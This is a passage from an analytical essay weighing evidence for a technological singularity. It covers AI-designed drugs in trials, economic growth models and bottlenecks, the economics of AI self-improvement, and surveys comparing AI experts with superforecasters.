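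Two limits remain even for an excellent drug. First, rare harms appear only in large groups. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, physicians can be 95% sure that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. Second, some diseases develop slowly. To test a drug that prevents dementia, researchers have to give it to people before the disease would appear, then wait to see who develops it. AI could shorten that wait by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts dementia, but researchers would have to check that sign against what happens to patients, as the heart drugs show.

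### AI-designed drugs in trials

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of the first drugs that companies found with AI. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four succeeded. At the usual phase 2 success rate of 29%, four or more drugs out of ten would succeed about a third of the time, so AI may not have improved phase 2 results at all. If both rates held for future AI-found drugs and the later stages stayed the same, about 18% of drugs entering phase 1 would win approval, more than double the current share.

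The drug researchers would expect that pattern. Success in Phase 1 depends largely on whether a molecule is well made, which chemistry and existing data can help predict. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether the molecule's target matters in the disease, which biologists often do not know.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is among the most promising drugs designed with AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In results published in 2025, 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were small and the trial was short, so a larger trial must confirm the benefit. Although discovery was fast, more than four years passed between choosing the candidate and publishing these results.

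Other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's treatment for eczema did no better than a placebo in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit did not last. As of April 2026, no fully AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had passed phase 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). That claim depends on what counts as "fully", because Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which chemists found with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning, succeeded in two phase 3 trials in December 2025.

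### More ideas than tests

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

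These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey covers more than biology. A growing backlog can also have some benefit. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the supply from ten to fifteen, it still runs ten tests, but it can choose the ten most promising ideas. The gain depends on how well scientists, or their AI systems, can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them.

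Automation can speed up some experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it directed tests of more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. It found recipes that cut production costs by about 40%. Robots could run so many tests because each reaction is small and takes only hours. In medicine, however, the slow steps often involve patients.

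### Living longer

Kurzweil's forecasts for life extension depend on all of these steps. He expects people who look after their health to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, when medicine would add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. He also expects computer simulations to replace much of the testing in people. Amodei suggested that his compressed century might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, which he compared with the near-doubling of life expectancy during the twentieth century.

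In 2024, however, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that life expectancy in ten of the longest-lived or richest populations rose by only about 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, less than three months a year, and that the gains were slowing. The great rise of the twentieth century came largely from preventing deaths among children and young adults, a gain that medicine cannot repeat. An old person who survives cancer soon faces a high risk of dying from something else.

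These figures show how large a change Kurzweil's forecast requires within a few years. A treatment for ageing itself would have to exist already or pass through trials very quickly, and his earlier forecast of rejuvenation by 2024 failed. The figures do not refute his current forecast, because its date has not arrived and they come from a period without any treatment for ageing itself.

Nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within Amodei's ten years, but a trial could show the effect of a powerful drug against ageing in about three. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so a drug that gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds would halve their risk. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. In a trial with 5,000 people in each group, roughly 300 would die in three years without the drug and 150 with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Researchers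 have lengthened the lives of mice with several drugs, including rapamycin, but no trial has yet shown that a drug makes people live longer by slowing ageing.

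## Economics: bottlenecks and the growth of output

Clinical trials are a bottleneck in one industry. Economists study how much all such bottlenecks together affect gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. They can't infer this effect from trends in computing, because those trends show how fast one input is getting cheaper but not how much more people can produce with it.

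### Growth eras

Robin Hanson thinks economic history makes a singularity fairly likely. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article from 2008, he divided the past into eras of roughly steady growth:

| Era | Time to double | Faster than the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

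For the earliest era, Hanson used the growth of population as a stand-in for output. If a new transition made growth 60 to 250 times faster again, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is faster than his own figures imply.)

Two transitions are too few to give much evidence of when a third might come. Output doubled about seven times in the farming era and had doubled ten times in the industrial era by 2008, so by that comparison a transition was already overdue. A comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared gave an estimate of about 2075. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) had suggested a switch to fast growth in roughly 150 years.

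Hanson's eras are open to question. He took his figures for the past 7,000 years from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, and the essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to argue that growth sped up gradually. Starting from the year 0, successive doublings of world output took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still. On this reading, growth went through one long acceleration that ended in the 1970s, rather than a regular series of jumps.

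Hanson's account of what could cause another jump doesn't depend on the dates. Improving a single sector would not be enough, because farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly the whole economy. Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. If many jobs lie on a plateau just above the waterline, a small rise would let machines do all of them at once, and the slow rise beforehand would give little warning.

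### Gordon's measurements

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, drew a very different conclusion from more recent and more reliable figures. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he tracked growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of innovation. In the United States it averaged 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% during the internet boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.4% over the following decade.

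Computing power grew exponentially through most of that slowdown. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that the computing power on a desk today is roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Gordon's explanation is that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed almost everything people did, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information. He expected US output per hour to grow by only about 1.2% a year until 2040.

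Gordon's figures are strong evidence that exponential growth in computing does not automatically speed up the economy. They are weaker evidence against a future transition, because an economist with equally good figures in 1700 would have had little reason to expect the Industrial Revolution.

The latest data are ambiguous. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He thought the gains from earlier investment in AI were starting to appear, but wanted to see several more periods of growth to confirm it. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found underlying gains close to zero after allowing for the surge in investment. Tighter immigration policy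 also raised average productivity by removing workers from low-productivity industries such as farming.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, revised version published in 2021), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked what the statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching. His model holds labour constant and assumes that technology makes capital (machines, buildings and software) 10% more effective every year and that firms can replace labour with information capital fairly easily. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same, because capital gradually takes over production (Overcoming Bias, *Failed Singularity Model*).

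The model predicts several trends that economists can check. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six tests:

| What an approaching singularity would show | What Nordhaus found | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | None |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising slowly | About a century away |
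| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, prices were falling slowly | None |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It was falling slightly relative to output | None |
| Information technology dominates the stock of capital | Its share was rising slowly | More than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | None |

The data therefore contradicted four of the six predictions, and the other two implied a singularity no earlier than about 2100. The published version also covers how easily capital replaces labour and how much productivity growth is missing from official statistics.

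These tests are useful because they replace an argument about computers with measurements of the economy. But the dates depend on slow trends staying slow, and Hanson's plateau is a reason to doubt that they will. If machines have to reach a certain level before they can replace most workers, capital's share could rise slowly for decades and then jump.

Economists also disagree about what one of the tests should show. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates several of Nordhaus's indicators every month but leaves out the ratio of capital to output. It argues that the ratio should eventually fall, because each unit of capital would produce more and more once labour no longer limited its output.

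In July 2026 the Stanford tracker found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of its 12 indicators were neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence of transformation, including interest rates and electricity generation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. "Strong" means that the figure is higher than 95% of simulations based on earlier data, so fewer than one of the 12 indicators would be expected to reach that level by chance if nothing had changed. However, both strong indicators continue rises that began long before recent AI. Haver Analytics found that labour's share of US income had not, by early 2026, fallen further in the way many people expect AI to cause.

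### How a scarce input limits output

Whether cheap computing can transform the economy depends heavily on how well machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machine input becomes 1% cheaper relative to human input, firms raise the ratio of machine to human input by σ%. When σ is zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

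A standard production function combines machine input M and human input H with equal weights:

Y = (½Mᵖ + ½Hᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 0.5, then p is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2MH/(M + H). Start with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output, and then increase only the machines:

| Machine input | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
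| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and human work, is 0.5, even infinitely many machines only double output, because each unit of output still needs some human work. If σ is 1 or more, output has no such limit. Nordhaus set σ to 1.25 in his simulation, so he had already assumed a value that permits a singularity when he looked for signs of one.

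The same formula explains why a technology can improve enormously while its share of the economy shrinks. If σ is 0.5 and firms pay each input according to what an extra unit adds to output, then raising machine input from 1 to 10 cuts the machines' share of income from 50% to 9%. The rest goes to people, who have become the scarce input.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which has gone on for more than 200 years, from textile looms to computers. Their other main point, as Jones (2025) sums it up, is that growth is limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The idea comes from the economist William Baumol. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did in Beethoven's day, but their wages have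 to keep up with those in industries where productivity has risen. Live music therefore becomes more expensive, and work whose productivity rises slowly takes up a growing share of spending.

Their model doesn't rule out a singularity. Growth can continue as long as machines keep taking over new tasks, and it can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on humans still having to do some essential tasks.

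Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much such "weak links" matter. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks, and very little from making them better at tasks they already did. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

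To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which makes tasks hard to substitute. They calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same:

- Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Unlimited software would raise output by about 1%, or by 2% if σ were 0.5.
- Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by a little under 20%, by 50% if σ were 0.5, and to more than three times its present level if σ were 0.75.

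These gains are very small, but the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice, some people whose jobs AI took over would move to the remaining tasks and relieve the bottleneck. A programmer might retrain as an electrician, though this would take time.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the economy over time, with AI helping to produce new ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. Growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. If people must always do 5% of tasks and machines do the other 95% infinitely well, output rises about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks.

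The historical estimate has a serious weakness because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about how many tasks each industry had automated in each period. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this by calling their measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the measured advantage of machines in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their warning about weak links rests mainly on the low value of σ, which separate evidence supports, but their dates are much less well supported.

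Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is an example of this gap. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Both rates would be extraordinary by the standards of the past century. They disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will need people, and less about whether tasks depend on one another.

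Other recent models can support either view. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data that the economy generates, and under some conditions they eventually take over every task even though the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical tasks cannot be automated with any amount of computing power, so human labour remains necessary. Nursing a patient with dementia and rewiring an old building are possible examples. Robotics engineers are better placed than economists to judge how long such tasks will remain impossible to automate.

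### When research feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop only in research, and economists describe that loop with two exponents. Let A be the level of technology, g its growth rate and R the amount of research effort. Then

g = k × Rᵃ / Aᵇ

where k is a constant. The exponent a shows how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

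If the number of human researchers is fixed and b is above zero, growth gradually slows. If AI does the research instead and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − b), so it keeps increasing if a is greater than b. If a exceeds b by 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third six. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and five months. If b exceeds a by 0.5, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third two years, so growth keeps slowing and there is no explosion.

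Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models the singularity without the economics. He measures AI by processor speed, assumes that human engineers are 100 times as intelligent as the machines, and lets AI replace the engineers when it catches up. His equations then give a singularity in about 12 years. But the basic version sets a at 1 and b at zero, so ideas never get harder to find. The chip industry's experience contradicts this, since it needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going. When Kendiukhov makes AI's growth rate depend only on the logarithm of its level, the singularity disappears.

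Economists can estimate the ratio a/b from past data. If technology grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so a/b equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 favours an explosion. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reported ratios of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. A year later Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Software therefore looks much closer to the threshold than most industries, but nobody knows whether AI research is above or below it.

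Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested the loop with current data. They assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. But research effort need not rise in proportion to efficiency, so they add two links. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models make research more productive. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

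Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point, compounded. Since the engineers probably overestimated the effect, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

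Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be rising much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is most useful for identifying what AI companies would have to disclose.

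A loop can also run for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also think the acceleration might stay confined to work that programs can check.

The number of human researchers can also limit research, though the limit may be high. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity with unlimited computing power is at most L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where L is the number of human researchers and α is in effect the share of research tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.5, automating half the tasks allows up to four times as much research, and automating 90% allows up to 100 times as much. The limit rises steeply because the researchers all move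 to the tasks AI cannot do. AI has to become cheaper to run as well as more capable, since otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed and growth fades.

### Does computing power limit the loop?

In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of models, and most of the rest went into experiments. If ideas and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, a million automated researchers with no more chips than today would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

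In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. One version of their analysis gave about 2.6, which would let research labour make up for scarce computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the estimate was close to zero, which would stop the loop almost at once. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's acceleration assumes an elasticity of 1, which lies between these results. The data cover too few companies and years to settle the question.

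Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a different problem the same year when they found that much of the progress in algorithms helps only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough computing power to use them, so capability stops rising soon after the supply of chips does. But they point out that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected more chips every year. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on a small scale.

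Proponents add that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This answer works if small experiments reliably predict how large models behave, but less well if each generation needs bigger tests than the last. More chips could also relieve the shortage, but then the loop depends on factories, electricity and investors.

### The economic case for explosive growth

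Some of the most detailed arguments for rapid growth come from economic theory. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI that could do most human work would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or about 30% a year. At that rate, output would double in about two years and eight months.

Their main argument is that AI could remove the limit that the supply of workers places on output. Today, doubling the number of machines less than doubles output, because there are no more people to run them. If AI systems can do the work, investors can double the workers as well as the machines, and output doubles too. Part of the extra output then pays for research, which makes every worker more productive. Suppose an AI worker and its equipment earn back their cost in a year, and the owners spend half the earnings on more of them.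 Before allowing for wear and rising costs, the AI workforce would grow by 50% a year, while the world's human population grows by less than 1%.

This theory could also explain the acceleration that *Hyperbolic growth* describes. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke in the twentieth century when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because companies that became richer would build more of them. Davidson made a similar case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and concluded that growth of 30% a year was plausible this century.

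Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive but did not claim high confidence that explosive growth would happen. Davidson and three economists have since included bottlenecks in a model of how different kinds of research support one another. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they find that a singularity is still possible if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

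Economics therefore gives some support to both proponents and sceptics. Jones and Tonetti accept that full automation can produce explosive growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some tasks may hold it back. The proponents' case is weakest where it relies on AI that can replace people in nearly all work, including physical work, because economic theory can't show when engineers will build such AI.

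### Changing how organisations work

Even a capable machine raises output only when organisations use it well. When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout of belts and shafts. Most of the big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work.

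Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the effects of AI will likewise depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on the speed of technical progress. They still consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow.

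Surveys from 2026 fit this picture so far. In December, *Fortune* reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. McKinsey found that 37% of companies saw some effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

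These figures are good evidence that AI spreads slowly, but they mostly describe what firms did with earlier, weaker models. An AI system that could take over a whole job would require less reorganisation than one that helps with parts of it, and new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. Competition could then force older firms to change faster than they did with electricity. Hospitals, schools and government departments face less competition and more regulation, so they may take much longer.

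Slow adoption is also a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies. They can change their own methods within months, as OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards AI coding suggests, and they don't need hospitals or shops to reorganise before they automate research. But they need money for chips, and most of it comes from investors who expect large profits. If other businesses keep gaining little from AI, the companies may find it harder to pay for the next generation of models.

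## Whose forecasts deserve trust

Investors and governments can't check every growth model or claim about neurons, so they have to decide whose judgement to rely on. They have often relied on AI researchers for judgements about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize the next year for his work on neural networks. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that "these scientists and experts have called on the world to act".

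In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) object that Guterres presented the statement as the agreed view of experts. AI experts disagree about whether advanced AI would be good or bad, and about whether it will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini add that detailed knowledge of today's systems is not enough to describe machines that nobody has built. Hinton thinks temperament separates the optimists from the pessimists, and has called himself "mildly depressed".

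### What the two sides disagree about

Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ less over technology than over three other questions:

- Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
- How much history should a forecaster use, and how far ahead should the forecast reach? Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead.
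- Will new ideas overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear? If they do, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks win, it stagnates.

Fisher and Severini think that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions. They are most convincing about the time frame, because past data can't show how long a trend will last. They are less convincing about bottlenecks, which economists can partly measure. The question about intelligence matters less if people ask only what machines can do, as Chalmers does. Fisher and Severini also say that proponents must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil's argument depends on that growth, but Good's requires only machines that design better machines.

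Fisher and Severini want governments to widen their idea of expertise and consult more philosophers, political theorists and people who study how knowledge works. The specialist critics would choose different experts, including biologists and physicians. Fisher and Severini also blame universities, where scholars often dismiss questions about the very long run and so leave them to people in the technology industry.

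### Attempts to bring the fields together

Some researchers had already tried to get the two sides to answer each other. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recalls conference sessions on the singularity in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, which brought in philosophers, computer scientists and others. The organisers had found it hard to judge the critics' arguments because they couldn't tell which claims the critics were attacking. They then invited both sides to write for a book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), in which a known critic answers each essay.

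The exchanges clarified some disagreements. Modis argued in the book that growth follows S-curves, and Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how soon the curves would level off. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but saw no reason to think it would matter more than earlier steps in evolution. Eden concluded that careful accounts of the singularity all involve superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break with the past. But the accounts describe two different events, either machines surpassing people or people enhancing themselves.

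Eden also complained that many opponents attacked the legitimacy of the debate, sometimes by treating film plots as if researchers believed them. The book gave the subject a place in academic publishing, but it did not lead to agreed tests or dates. In Japan, the astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda helped run public discussions called the Singularity Salon. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, founded there in 2015, brought neuroscientists and engineers together to design AI modelled on the brain's overall layout. Today's leading AI systems came from elsewhere and owe little to that approach.

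### Surveys of AI researchers

Eden thought that AI experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive, but their forecasts vary widely in surveys. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online copy of their paper, gives a median of 2040 for people from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 for the most-cited AI authors. The median for all 170 respondents was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some gave dates centuries away.

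Only 31% of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. Bostrom later used such surveys as evidence in his influential book *Superintelligence*. Fisher and Severini suspect that he was partly counting the opinions of people who already believed in a singularity. The ten-year gap between the two groups' forecasts suggests that the choice of respondents mattered, though both forecasts fall in the same century.

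A survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017 found AI researchers divided over Good's mechanism. The 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. One question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. Of those who answered it, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even and 50% thought it unlikely.

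Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the 69-year gap to wording, and adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast until they were asked for one.

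Specialists in the relevant part of AI also disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is and when it might happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) documents this disagreement through interviews with people at leading AI companies and others who have published on self-improving systems.

### Comparing specialists with trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In one project it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

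The institute chose those people because they disagreed, and the groups in its larger panel differ much less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces this panel, known as LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median specialist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among specialists and 2047 among superforecasters. The specialists' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

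Such questions ask people to predict what a panel will say, and the answers are easy to misread. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a third of the panel to call it rapid, which does not mean that they see a one-in-three chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and post that had announced LEAP's first results after readers complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

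Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated forecasts about AI from forecasts about its effects. They asked for US economic growth in the late 2040s, first overall and then on the assumption that AI progress is "rapid". In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and can do years of research in months or days. The median forecasts were:

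| Group | People in sample | Annual growth, overall forecast | Annual growth if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3% is far below the 30% that some growth models allow. Karger and colleagues found that specialists disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups.

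The economic question matters so much because, on a rough calculation, the economists' overall forecast depends more on the growth they expect in the rapid scenario than on the probability they give it. They gave that scenario a 14% chance. If they raised this to 50% and kept their growth figures, their overall forecast would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. If they kept the 14% but expected growth of 30% in that scenario, it would rise to about 6%.

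The study has two important limits. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 specialists, but only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before AI proved several famous conjectures.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI. Three were about its results on benchmarks, and the fourth was about when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. On average, specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Knowledge of AI helped, but most specialists still expected slower progress.

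The pattern was different for green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that continued current trends. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's views about risks by 2100, so a good short-term record is weak evidence for a forecast about 2045.

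The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. That November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

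LEAP's panel had also expected a longer wait. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 277 specialists gave AI about a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

Part of this caution came from the rules. The institute accepts a solution only when two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally agree with it, so the panel's question cannot be settled before late 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, partly because Hassabis had said that DeepMind might be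 a year and a half from a solution.

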